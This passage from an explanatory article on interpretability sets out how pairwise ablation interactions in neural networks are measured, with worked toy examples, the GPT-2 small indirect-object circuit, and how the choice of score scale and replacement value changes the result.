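# Pairwise ablation interactions in neural networks: joint ablation, single ablations and the mixed second derivative

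## Ablation, output scores and derivatives

Ablation is a common way to find out what a part of a trained neural network does. Researchers replace the part's output with a value that carries no information about the task, run the network again, and see how much worse its answer gets. Ablating two parts together often worsens the answer by more or less than the sum of the two separate effects. This difference is the interaction between the parts. It is closely related to the mixed second derivative, which measures how the network output's sensitivity to one part changes as the other part's output changes.

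### Units and the residual stream

Most of the measurements come from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a shared running sum, called the residual stream. The sum starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer then takes the current sum as its input ("reads" it) and adds its output to the sum.

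A layer has two stages. Several attention heads work side by side, and after them comes an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that treats each position separately. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the layer as

z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)

x′ = z + MLP(z)

where x is the stream coming in, h₁ to hₙ are the heads and x′ is the stream going out. All heads of one layer receive the same x, so none of them depends on its neighbours. A head in the next layer receives x′, which contains everything the earlier heads added. That is how one part of a transformer comes to depend on another.

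A head moves information between positions by drawing on the stream at some earlier tokens, weighted by its attention, and adding the result to the stream at the current token. An MLP layer consists of neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector scaled by how active the neuron is. A "unit" is any neuron, head or whole MLP layer whose output one can replace. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each word in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

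### The indirect object task

The best-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and a plausible mistake is "John", the subject. A model can solve the task by collecting the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

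| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that copied information to produce a further signal of the repeat |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last token, pick up these signals and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
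| Name mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do little of this copying normally, and take it over when the name movers are ablated |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |

Researchers label each head by its layer and number, counting both from zero, so L9H9, one of the name movers, is head 9 of layer 9.

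### What replaces the output

Zero ablation sets the unit's output to zero. This is the simplest choice, but it is somewhat arbitrary because zero is not inherently a neutral value inside a network. Wang and colleagues point out that later units may rely on an earlier unit's average output as a constant offset, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice.

Mean ablation puts in the unit's average output over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation puts in the output that the same unit produces on some other prompt. Both leave part of the unit's contribution standing: as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, they delete the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep whatever is constant. Suppose a unit puts out 7 on the prompt at hand, 5 on average over the reference prompts, and 4 on one particular other prompt. Zero ablation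 moves the output by 7, mean ablation by 2 and resample ablation by 3. (There are fancier options too; *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists replacement values found by optimisation.)

The reference prompts determine what an ablation removes. For the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues used sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats in these sentences, so a head's average output over them contains no signal of a repeat, though it still contains the information that the head outputs some name. An average over ordinary task sentences would have kept the information that some name occurs twice, which the circuit uses.

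Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend taking replacement values from a second prompt. This is resample ablation, one form of activation patching, which is the broader name for copying outputs between runs. A second prompt lets the experimenter change one feature and hold the others fixed. It also tends to keep the network closer to states it normally visits, whereas a mean may be a vector that no input produces. However, resampling adds noise. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and saw substantial differences between them, so they averaged over the prompts.

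### Later units run again

After the replacement, every later unit runs again on the altered residual stream. Ablating an S-inhibition head, for example, changes the input to the name movers, so their attention shifts back towards "John" and their outputs change, even though they were not ablated themselves. The change in the answer includes these downstream effects.

McGrath and colleagues call this the total effect of a unit. The direct effect includes only the unit's direct path to the logits, with every other unit held at its original output. They measured both effects for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that they correlated poorly except in the late layers, because the layers after the ablated one changed their outputs in ways that offset the ablation.

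Pairwise interactions depend on recomputation. If later units kept their original outputs and the final normalisation step kept its original scale, each logit would be a weighted sum of the units' outputs. The effects of any two ablations would then add exactly, and every interaction would be zero.

### The output score and the ablation effect

Comparing two runs requires a single number from each, the output score Y. For the indirect object task, Y is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. A logit difference of 3.56 on one prompt means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John" (e to the power 3.56). The mean probability of the right name was only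 49%, because other continuations also receive some probability.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability as a score because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a unit that adds 1 to it does so more or less regardless of what the other units have contributed. By their estimate, increasing a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. Accuracy is cruder still, since it doesn't change until the top answer does. But the logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, so it is worth looking at the two logits separately.

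The ablation effect of a unit A is the drop in the score between two runs:

E(A) = Y(intact) − Y(A ablated)

where the intact network is the one with nothing ablated. Say that the intact run gives "Mary" a logit of 16.0 and "John" 12.4, so Y is 3.6. With one S-inhibition head ablated the logits are 15.5 and 13.1, and Y is 2.4. The effect of the head on this prompt is 1.2. These logits are invented, but the size is realistic. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran resample ablations on 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the S-inhibition head L8H6 had a mean effect of 1.21 (with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 either way), about a third of the mean score that Wang and colleagues reported.

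Effects can be negative. The negative name mover L10H7 has a mean effect of −1.25 in the same measurements, so the model does better on the task without it. Small effects are harder to interpret. L9H9 has an effect of only 0.29, although it is a name mover and copies the right answer. Some papers subtract in the other order, ablated minus intact, which flips every sign.

### Gradient, second derivatives and Hessian

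An ablation moves a unit's output all the way to its replacement value. Derivatives describe what a very small move does. Take a toy network in which two units put out the numbers a and b, and the score is

Y = 3a + 2b + 5ab

Let both outputs be 1 in the intact network, so that Y = 10. If a rises slightly while b stays fixed, Y rises at the rate 3 + 5b, which is the derivative of Y with respect to a. The derivative with respect to b is 2 + 5a. The gradient is the pair of these derivatives, (3 + 5b, 2 + 5a), and at a = b = 1 it equals (8, 7).

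A second derivative measures how one of these rates changes. The rate for a, 3 + 5b, does not contain a, so the second derivative in a alone is 0, and likewise for b. The mixed second derivative measures how the rate for a changes as b changes. Differentiating 3 + 5b with respect to b gives 5, so each increase of 1 in b raises the rate for a by 5. This increase comes entirely from the product term. Without that term, the rate for a would be 3 for every value of b.

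Doing it in the other order, differentiating 2 + 5a with respect to a, also gives 5. The two orders agree for any function whose second derivatives are continuous, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the usual operations of a transformer (softmax, layer normalisation, and the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU) are well behaved enough for this. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives:

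| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 5 |
| **b** | 5 | 0 |

The off-diagonal entries are the mixed second derivatives, while the diagonal entries measure how Y curves as one output changes alone. Adding a² to the score would change the top left entry to 2 and leave both 5s as they are. With one number for each head of GPT-2 small, the table would have 144 rows and 144 columns, and its off-diagonal entries would cover 10,296 distinct pairs of heads.

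One backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the derivative of the score with respect to every unit's output. The derivative for an early unit includes its effects through later units, as does an ablation in which later units are recomputed.

### Attribution patching

The gradient gives a cheap guess at an ablation effect. Multiply the derivative by the distance that the ablation would move the output:

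E(A) ≈ (derivative of Y with respect to A's output) × (original output − replacement)

For a unit that outputs a vector, the product is a dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the method under that name as a linear approximation to activation patching. In the toy network, zero ablation of the first unit moves a from 1 to 0, so the estimate is 8 × 1 = 8. The true effect is also 8, because the score drops from 10 to 2 at a = 0, b = 1.

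The match is exact because Y is linear in a when b is held fixed. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) treats the score, with later layers recomputed, as a function of t. At t = 0 the unit has its original output, and at t = 1 it has the replacement. The true effect is the difference between the scores at these two points. Attribution patching extends the slope at t = 0 as a straight line to t = 1, which makes it a first-order estimate. If the score curves between the two points, the estimate is off. With 3a² in place of 3a in the toy network, the intact score is still 10 and the true effect is still 8, but the derivative at a = 1 is 11, so the estimate is 11.

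People accept these errors because ablating every unit separately can take too many runs. Measuring the effects of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on one prompt takes only 145 runs, one intact and one for each head. But Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron outputs in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each position as a separate unit. Attribution patching needs two forward runs, to get the original and the replacement outputs, and one backward pass, however many units there are. Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter. They rank the units by estimated effect, then carry out real ablations from the top of the list. The ablations reveal which units the estimate overrated, but they may miss a unit whose estimate is wrongly close to zero, because it ranks far down the list.

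## Measuring interaction with four runs of the network

A list of single ablation effects does not tell a researcher what happens when two units go at once. Finding that out takes one more run for each pair. Here are invented scores for two attention heads, A and B, on the unfinished sentence about Mary and John:

| Run | Score Y | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.6 | |
| A ablated | 2.4 | E(A) = 1.2 |
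| B ablated | 3.1 | E(B) = 0.5 |
| A and B ablated | 1.4 | E(A and B) = 2.2 |

The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the single effects do not account for:

I(A,B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

In the example it is 2.2 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.5. Writing each effect as a difference of scores gives the same quantity directly from the four runs:

I(A,B) = Y(A ablated) + Y(B ablated) − Y(both ablated) − Y(intact)

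The four runs have to use the same prompt and replacement values. If the joint run takes A's replacement from a different prompt than the single run did, the difference between the two replacements becomes part of I. Later units also have to be recomputed in each run. If A is in an earlier layer than B, ablating A alone can change B's output, but in the joint run B's output is fixed at its replacement value. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) makes this comparison for an attention head and an MLP, recomputing later units in the joint run, and calls the gap the interaction magnitude.

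Different pairs can reuse the intact run and the single runs, but each pair needs its own joint run. For the heads of GPT-2 small, measuring every pair adds 10,296 joint runs per prompt to the 145 intact and single runs, for a total of 10,441.

### The effect of B once A is gone

The conditional effect of B given A is the further drop in the score when B is ablated in a network that already lacks A:

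E(B given A) = Y(A ablated) − Y(both ablated)

One can reach the joint ablation in two steps, first ablating A and then B. The joint effect is therefore the sum of the two drops:

E(A and B) = E(A) + E(B given A)

Putting this into the definition of I cancels E(A) and leaves

I(A,B) = E(B given A) − E(B)

The interaction is the amount by which B's effect changes when A is ablated. In the example, B's effect grows from 0.5 to 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0, so the interaction is 0.5.

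The definition is symmetric in A and B, so I(A,B) also equals E(A given B) − E(A). With B ablated, A's effect grows from 1.2 to 3.1 − 1.4 = 1.7, which is again an increase of 0.5. The two changes are always equal in absolute size, but they can differ in proportion. Here B's effect doubles and A's grows by about 42%. The changes are equal even when A comes earlier in the network and B cannot influence it, so you can't tell from an interaction which unit depends on the other.

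The conditional reading also allows a search that takes fewer runs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this reading to look for backup units, whose effect grows once another unit or group is ablated. It computes each candidate's conditional effect on the whole vector of logits and ranks the candidates by how much the size of this effect grows. Because the ablated group is fixed in advance, each candidate needs only two runs of its own, one with the group present and one with it ablated.

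### The sign convention

A positive interaction here always means that joint ablation does more damage than the two single effects add up to, and a negative one that it does less. The sign flips in work that starts from the score rather than from the drop in the score. The usual quantity there is the second difference,

Y(both ablated) − Y(A ablated) − Y(B ablated) + Y(intact)

which is −I. To convert a published value, look at the term for the run with both units ablated. If it has a minus sign in front of it, the formula agrees with I. If it has a plus sign, multiply by −1.

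The same paper can use both sign conventions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a cross-interaction between two components, which equals I, and an interaction between one component and everything that runs alongside it, which is a second difference. For the name mover L9H9, the latter is −2.28. The head's effect is 0.29 when the computation alongside it comes from the original prompt and 2.58 when it comes from the replacement prompt. Measured as damage, this interaction is +2.28.

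### Three toy networks

In each network below, unit A outputs a = 1 and unit B outputs b = 1, and ablating a unit sets its output to 0.

| Network | Y intact | Y, A ablated | Y, B ablated | Y, both ablated | E(A) | E(B) | E(A and B) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = a + b (independent contributions) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Y = ab (both needed) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
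| Y = a + b − ab (either suffices) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

For Y = a + b, a ranking by single ablations gives each unit a score of 1, and the sum of the two scores correctly predicts the effect of ablating both units.

For Y = ab the ranking is identical, since each unit again scores 1. But adding the two effects predicts a drop of 2, when Y was only 1 to begin with. Both units matter, but the sum overstates their joint contribution because it counts the same point twice.

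The ranking fails altogether for Y = a + b − ab. Both units have an effect of 0, the same as units that do nothing, so pruning every unit with zero effect removes both and loses the whole score. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra, where the other string players usually cover for one who is missing, but nobody covers for the whole section. A partial remedy is to prune one unit at a time and measure each effect in the already pruned network. This keeps whichever of A and B is tested second, so it finds half of the mechanism.

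Gradients in the intact network can't distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit either. Suppose a unit C also outputs 1 but has no influence on Y. The derivative of Y = a + b − ab with respect to b is 1 − a, which is 0 while A is active, so B and C have the same output, the same derivative and the same single ablation effect. Ablating A raises B's effect to 1 but leaves C's at 0. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit on all three measures, and hence on any score computed from them. Perfect dormancy is an extreme case, but a nearly dormant backup will still rank low.

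An experimenter can also start with both units ablated and restore one. Restoring B raises the score from Y(both ablated) to Y(A ablated), and the increase is E(B given A). Restoring either unit alone does nothing if Y = ab, but brings back the full score if Y = a + b − ab. Heimersheim and Nanda's corresponding advice for real circuits is that ablating from the intact run finds both inputs of an AND gate but misses those of an OR gate, while restoring from the corrupted run does the reverse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the ADDER gate, which behaves like Y = a + b, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that both directions detect it. Telling the three gates apart therefore takes both directions, which for a pair of units means all four runs. I is then the restoring effect minus the ablation effect.

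The gate names cover only some of the possibilities. In Y = 2a − ab, for example, B lowers the score, but only while A is active. The four scores are 1 (intact), 0 (A ablated), 2 (B ablated) and 0 (both ablated). The effects are 1 for A, −1 for B and 1 for the two together, so I = +1, the same as for the OR gate, although neither unit can stand in for the other. Reading I together with the single effects is therefore safer than reading it alone. Words like "synergy" can also mislead, because they may refer either to how the units produce the score or to the damage from losing them. In Y = ab, the units produce the score jointly, but ablating both does less damage than the sum of the two single effects.

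### Correlation, connection and joint effect

Correlation describes how two units' outputs vary together over many prompts, whereas the interaction concerns their effect on the score and is defined for a single prompt. If Y = a + b, the interaction is zero on every prompt, even if the two outputs always rise and fall together. If Y = a + b − ab and the outputs are independent coin tosses between 0 and 1, they are uncorrelated, but I is +1 whenever both come up 1. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) make a similar distinction in biology. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, they argue that gene expression profiles and brain imaging, which rely on correlation, do not necessarily identify causes, and they cite earlier work in which a gene's expression was only weakly related to its role in the cell.

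Two units can interact without a connection between them. Heads in the same layer never receive each other's output, but a later neuron may take both as input, and the interaction can arise there. Suppose the heads output a and b, which are both 1 normally and 0 when ablated, and the later neuron's output is the score. If the neuron computes the smaller of 1 and a + b, ablating either head leaves the score at 1 and ablating both takes it to 0, so I = +1. If it instead computes a + b − 1, or 0 when that is negative, ablating either head or both takes the score from 1 to 0, so I = −1.

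A connection can also produce an interaction without any multiplication or threshold. Let B copy A's output and let the score be Y = b. Ablating A, B or both takes the score from 1 to 0, exactly as with Y = ab, so I = −1. In this serial dependence, A affects the score only through B, so ablating either one removes the same contribution. The four runs cannot distinguish this from a network in which A and B are unconnected and a later unit multiplies their outputs. For such questions, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest path patching, which lets a replaced output reach only one chosen later unit and so can show whether B uses A's output. A connection does not guarantee an interaction, however. If B receives A's output but is already at its maximum, so that losing A leaves B's output unchanged, the effects may simply add.

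The joint effect is also different from the interaction. Of the three toy networks, Y = a + b has the largest joint effect but no interaction. A search that ranks pairs by joint effect will mostly return pairs of units whose single effects are already among the largest.

### Factorial experiments and genetics

The four runs form a two-by-two factorial experiment. For example, an agronomist might grow a crop with and without fertiliser, on both irrigated and dry plots, and measure the yield under all four combinations. The interaction is the gain from fertiliser on irrigated plots minus the gain on dry ones. An agronomist who started with unfertilised dry plots and changed only one factor at a time would never measure the yield with both fertiliser and irrigation, and so could not calculate the interaction.

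Geneticists use the same design to study pairs of mutations. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* describes four genotypes (the wild type, two single mutants and the double mutant) and compares the double mutant's fitness with the value expected if the mutations did not interact. That value may be the sum or the product of the single effects, depending on what the experimenters measured. The same problem of choosing a scale arises with a network's output scores.

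Geneticists call such an interaction epistasis. According to *Genetic interaction networks*, the term first described one gene variant masking the effect of another. The statistical sense came later, under the spelling "epistacy", and refers to a double mutant deviating from what the single mutants predict. The extreme case is synthetic lethality, in which an organism survives either mutation alone but not both together. Y = a + b − ab has this pattern. Geneticists class synthetic lethality as a negative interaction because they measure fitness, but it is positive under the damage convention.

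*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) likens ablating an attention head to a genetic knockout, and by 2005 Kaufman and colleagues had already applied a single method to both genes and neurons. For the neurons, they reanalysed experiments in which a laser destroyed pairs of sensory cells in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which finds food by following chemical gradients. The ASE pair contributed most to this behaviour, while the worms did better on average without the ASH pair. Kaufman and colleagues found a "negative interaction" between ASE and ASH for three of the four attractants they analysed, meaning that each pair contributed less when the other was intact than when it was destroyed. This corresponds to a positive I in the present convention, and it resembles Y = 2a − ab more than a case of two interchangeable parts. The evidence is indirect because the experiments covered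 only 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight cell pairs, and Kaufman and colleagues estimated the others with a regression model that explained 65–80% of the variance.

### Pairs of units in a digit classifier

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe an early application of this method to a trained artificial network in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a very small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and 10 outputs. After 100 passes through 60,000 training images, it classified 94.64% of 10,000 test images correctly. They ablated a unit by setting all its incoming weights to zero. Because the network has no bias terms, the unit then always outputs zero.

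They ablated the 20 units of the first hidden layer one at a time and then in all 190 pairs. Of the single ablations, removing unit 12 lowered accuracy the most, by 44.5 percentage points, and the network lost most of its ability to recognise 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Ablating unit 19 lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, with by far the largest loss on the 1s, and ablating unit 6 lowered it by only 1.4. Accuracy on some digits rose. For example, ablating unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the 5s by 5.7.

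Meyes and colleagues ablated pairs of units to look for redundancy, meaning features that one unit can still represent after the other is removed. The joint effect of units 4 and 16 exceeded the sum of their single effects by the largest margin of any pair. Units 12 and 19 overlapped on the 6s. The network still classified more than half of the 6s correctly with either unit ablated alone, but got them wrong with both ablated. Units in the same layer do not feed into one another, so these interactions must arise later, in the second hidden layer or the output.

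The interaction depends on more than the number of digits that only the joint ablation breaks. If an image scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each of those digits adds 1 to the total interaction. Each digit that either ablation would break on its own subtracts 1, because its joint effect is 1 and its two single effects sum to 2. These contributions offset each other in overall accuracy. The single effects of units 12 and 19 sum to 56.1 points, so their interaction in overall accuracy is positive only if ablating both lowers accuracy by more than 56.1 points, however many 6s the network gets wrong.

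When ablating two units together improves accuracy by more than the sum of their separate improvements, the interaction is negative, because effects are measured as damage. Ablating unit 5 raised accuracy on the 5s by 3.14 points and ablating unit 10 raised it by 0.45, but ablating both raised it by 5.16. As damage, these effects are −3.14, −0.45 and −5.16, so the interaction for that digit is −1.57 points.

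Meyes and colleagues conclude in general terms that pairwise ablations have a stronger effect than the summed effects of the single ablations. The evidence they describe comes from three pairs in one trained network, and they selected one of those pairs because it had the largest excess. They trained 20 more networks, but used them to check findings about single units. This evidence supports the conclusion that the units compensate for each other's loss in some pairs in this classifier, but not in most.

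Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, also found the opposite pattern, in which a second ablation repairs damage from the first. Their network played the arcade game Space Invaders and scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Cutting the connection from one neuron back to itself did more harm than cutting any other single connection, yet silencing the whole neuron, which removes that connection and ten others, had little impact. A researcher who ablated only one element at a time would have concluded that the neuron hardly mattered and that its connection to itself was essential. If A is the self-connection and B is the other ten connections, the joint effect is E(A) + E(B given A), so E(B given A) must be negative. This means that removing the other ten connections after the self-connection brings the score back up. Fakhar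 and Hilgetag also found a handful of pairs in which ablating one element restored performance lost by ablating the other.

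## What the measured interaction depends on

The interaction I(A,B) between two heads is computed from four scores. These depend on which number the experimenter chooses to read from the output, what to put in place of an ablated head, which prompts to run, and what state to put the rest of the network in. Changing any of these choices can change the size of I(A,B), and sometimes its sign.

### The scale of the score

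Suppose the four runs give logit differences of 4, 2, 2 and 0. Each single ablation costs 2 and the joint ablation costs 4, so the interaction is zero. Suppose also that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, so that the logit difference fixes the probability of "Mary". The same four runs then give three different interactions:

| Score | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | I |
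|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
| Log-probability | −0.018 | −0.127 | −0.127 | −0.693 | +0.46 |

Probability changes little with the logit when it is close to 1, so losing the first 2 logits lowers it by 10 percentage points and losing the next 2 lowers it by 38. Measured in probability, each head looks like a partial backup for the other. *Discourse on measurement* describes the same effect in psychology, where two influences that have additive effects on memory strength can interact in their effect on the probability of recall.

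When the output is measured as a probability, the sign of the interaction depends on the intact network's logit difference. If the same ablations take the logit difference from 0 to −2, −2 and −4, the probabilities are 0.500, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.018, and the interaction is −0.28. In log-probability the interaction is again +0.46, because log-probability is a concave function of the logit difference. Two heads with additive effects of the same sign on the logit difference therefore always have a positive interaction in log-probability.

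Accuracy is the most extreme case. If the logit difference is 3 in the intact network, 1 after either single ablation and −1 after the joint ablation, the effects on it are additive, but only the joint ablation makes the answer wrong, as in an OR gate (I = +1). If the values are instead 1, −1 and −3, the effects are still additive, but either single ablation makes the answer wrong, as in an AND gate (I = −1). Meyes and colleagues measured their digit classifier by accuracy, so some of the excess damage they found could come from additive losses that are only large enough together to make an image misclassified.

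Accuracy can also hide an interaction. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on sums, where it got 0% right, and on copying a repeated word sequence, where it got 99.5% right. If a model starts at 0% and no ablation improves it, all four runs score zero and so the interaction is zero. The log-probability of the right answer averaged −7.44 on the sums and −0.83 on the copying task, so it could still rise or fall on both.

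### Interactions that rescaling can remove

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome scale makes the effects additive. In a study they use as an example, people exposed only to smoke had 21.7 times the lung cancer risk of people exposed to neither smoke nor asbestos, those exposed only to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk, and those exposed to both had 43.1 times.

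Adding the two separate increases predicts a joint risk of 30.9, and multiplying the two risks predicts 221.3. The observed joint risk is somewhat higher than the additive prediction, though not significantly, and far lower than the multiplicative one.

With four runs of a network, the test of whether rescaling the scores could remove an interaction is whether the effect of one ablation changes direction when the other component is also ablated. A rescaling that preserves order cannot change which of two scores is higher. Suppose the scores are 3.0 (intact), 2.6 (B ablated), 1.5 (A ablated) and 1.8 (both ablated). Ablating B lowers the score by 0.4 in the intact network but raises it by 0.3 once A is ablated, and the directions of these effects stay the same on any increasing scale. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found such a reversal in GPT-2 small, in the backup name mover L11H2. Berrington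 de González and Cox advise formally testing whether chance could explain a reversal, since a small effect can easily have the wrong sign.

If neither unit's effect changes sign, and neither effect is zero in only one state, some increasing rescaling will make the four scores additive. The two heads with scores of 3.6, 2.4, 3.1 and 1.4 had an interaction of 0.5. Raising each score to the power 2.23 reduces it to about zero, but nobody can interpret a logit difference raised to that power. Removability in this formal sense is easy to achieve. A unit whose effect grows from 0.01 to 1 when another unit is ablated is still a backup, even though the interaction is removable. Berrington de González and Cox make the same point about medicine, where accepting only reversals as evidence would overlook important interactions.

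A rescaling is more persuasive when there is an independent reason for it. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, found that genetic scores for height had significantly different effects in men and women when height was in centimetres, but not when it was on a log scale. This makes sense because a gene variant that adds 1% to height adds more centimetres to a taller person. Across 32 traits, taking logarithms removed 23% of the 188 significant interactions with sex, and trying a range of power transformations removed 46%.

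In a real language model, the probability of "Mary" depends on the logits of every word, not only the two in the logit difference, so an ablation can raise the logit difference and lower the probability. A reversal on one of these scores may therefore not appear on the other.

### Choosing a scale

The logit difference suits questions about mechanism, because two units that contribute separately should have an interaction close to zero on that scale. Log-probability suits questions about pruning, because the usual training loss is the negative log-probability of the right token. Probability suits questions about how often the model will give the right answer. The asbestos study had a similar practical aim, which was to determine whether exposed workers needed special help to stop smoking. That depended on the number of extra cases, so the additive scale was the relevant one.

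When the choice of scale is unclear, *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends reporting results on two or more scales. This is easy with a network, because the same four runs can be used to calculate the interaction on every scale.

### The replacement value

For Y = ab, replacing a with a′ and b with b′ gives

I = −(a − a′)(b − b′)

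The interaction is proportional to how far each ablation moves its unit. If both units output 7 on the original prompt, average 5 across prompts and output 4 on the prompt used for resampling, then zero ablation gives an interaction of −49, mean ablation −4 and resample ablation −9. The interaction is positive if the replacement for a is above its original value and the replacement for b is below, so zero and mean ablation can give opposite signs on the same network and prompt.

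Zero ablation carries an extra risk. A head almost never outputs exactly zero, so the network's response to a zero may be a poor guide to how it normally operates. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) gives an extreme case from a small transformer compiled from a known program. The program stores a yes/no result in two complementary coordinates, so zeroing both creates a state that never occurs. With both zeroed, the output predicted the right answer worse than a constant guess.

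The measured interaction also depends on whether the code ablates the intended unit. Huang found a script that overwrote a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads. The resulting effects had a correlation of 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

With resample ablation, the choice of replacement prompt matters too. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared replacement prompts containing three unrelated names with prompts in which "Mary" and "John" trade places. A name still repeats after the swap, so the swap changes little in the heads that detect repetition. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one in the original run, and again by the effect of restoring each one in the replacement run. The two effects differ by the head's interaction with the rest of the network.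 The rankings had a correlation of 0.92 with swapped names and 0.51 with unrelated ones. Under the swap, all four induction heads fell out of the top 26, including one that ranked second with unrelated names.

### Three groups of heads under two ablations

Erramilli measured how much such choices matter for three groups of heads in GPT-2 small: the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers. The study used 128 pairs of names in four sentence frames, with the names in either order, giving eight prompt conditions. It ran each of 21 combinations of group ablations twice, replacing the heads' outputs once with zeros and once with each head's average output on the same template. It used the logit difference as the score.

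| Pair of groups | I, mean ablation | I, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Name movers and backup name movers | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Backup and negative name movers | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The interactions ranked in the same order in all eight conditions under both ablations. The largest interaction was 8% smaller under zero ablation than under mean ablation, and the middle one was 17% larger, so no single conversion factor relates the two methods. The gap between the two interactions was 0.75 under mean ablation (95% interval 0.56 to 0.93) and 0.41 under zero ablation (0.21 to 0.61). Because the groups differ in size, the interactions can also be divided by the number of head pairs. This widens the lead of the interaction between name movers and negative name movers, which becomes 6.8 times the middle interaction under mean ablation and 5.3 times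 under zero ablation.

The largest interaction is positive because the negative name movers have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. Under mean ablation, removing the negative name movers from the intact network raises the logit difference by 2.27, removing the name movers lowers it by 0.30, and removing both raises it by 0.14. Removing the negative name movers after the name movers are gone therefore raises the logit difference by only 0.44.

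The single effects were less stable than the interaction. Under zero ablation, the negative name movers have an effect of −2.34, the joint effect is −0.77 and the interaction is 1.68, which implies an effect of about −0.12 for the name movers. The model therefore does slightly better without the name movers under zero ablation, but worse without them under mean ablation. Once the negative name movers are ablated, ablating the name movers clearly harms the model under both methods (2.13 under mean ablation and 1.57 under zero ablation). On average, then, the effect of ablating the name movers changes sign under zero ablation, a reversal that no rescaling could remove, but not under mean ablation. An effect of −0.12 is weak evidence for a reversal, but it shows that the choice of replacement can decide whether an interaction counts as removable.

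Erramilli also tested whether the interactions help predict the effects of ablating arbitrary subsets of these heads, using 240 subsets, 256 name pairs and one template. A model with separate effects for each group had an average error of 0.386 logits. Adding the interaction between name movers and negative name movers reduced the error to 0.259, while adding the one between name movers and backups reduced it only to 0.377. The backup interaction is large when both groups are removed completely, but few of the tested subsets came close to removing both groups.

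### The state of the other units

The usual definition leaves every unit other than A and B free to run normally. Starting from a different state can reverse the answer. Suppose a later neuron adds up three inputs, subtracts 1, and limits the result to between 0 and 1:

Y = a + b + c − 1, limited to the range 0 to 1

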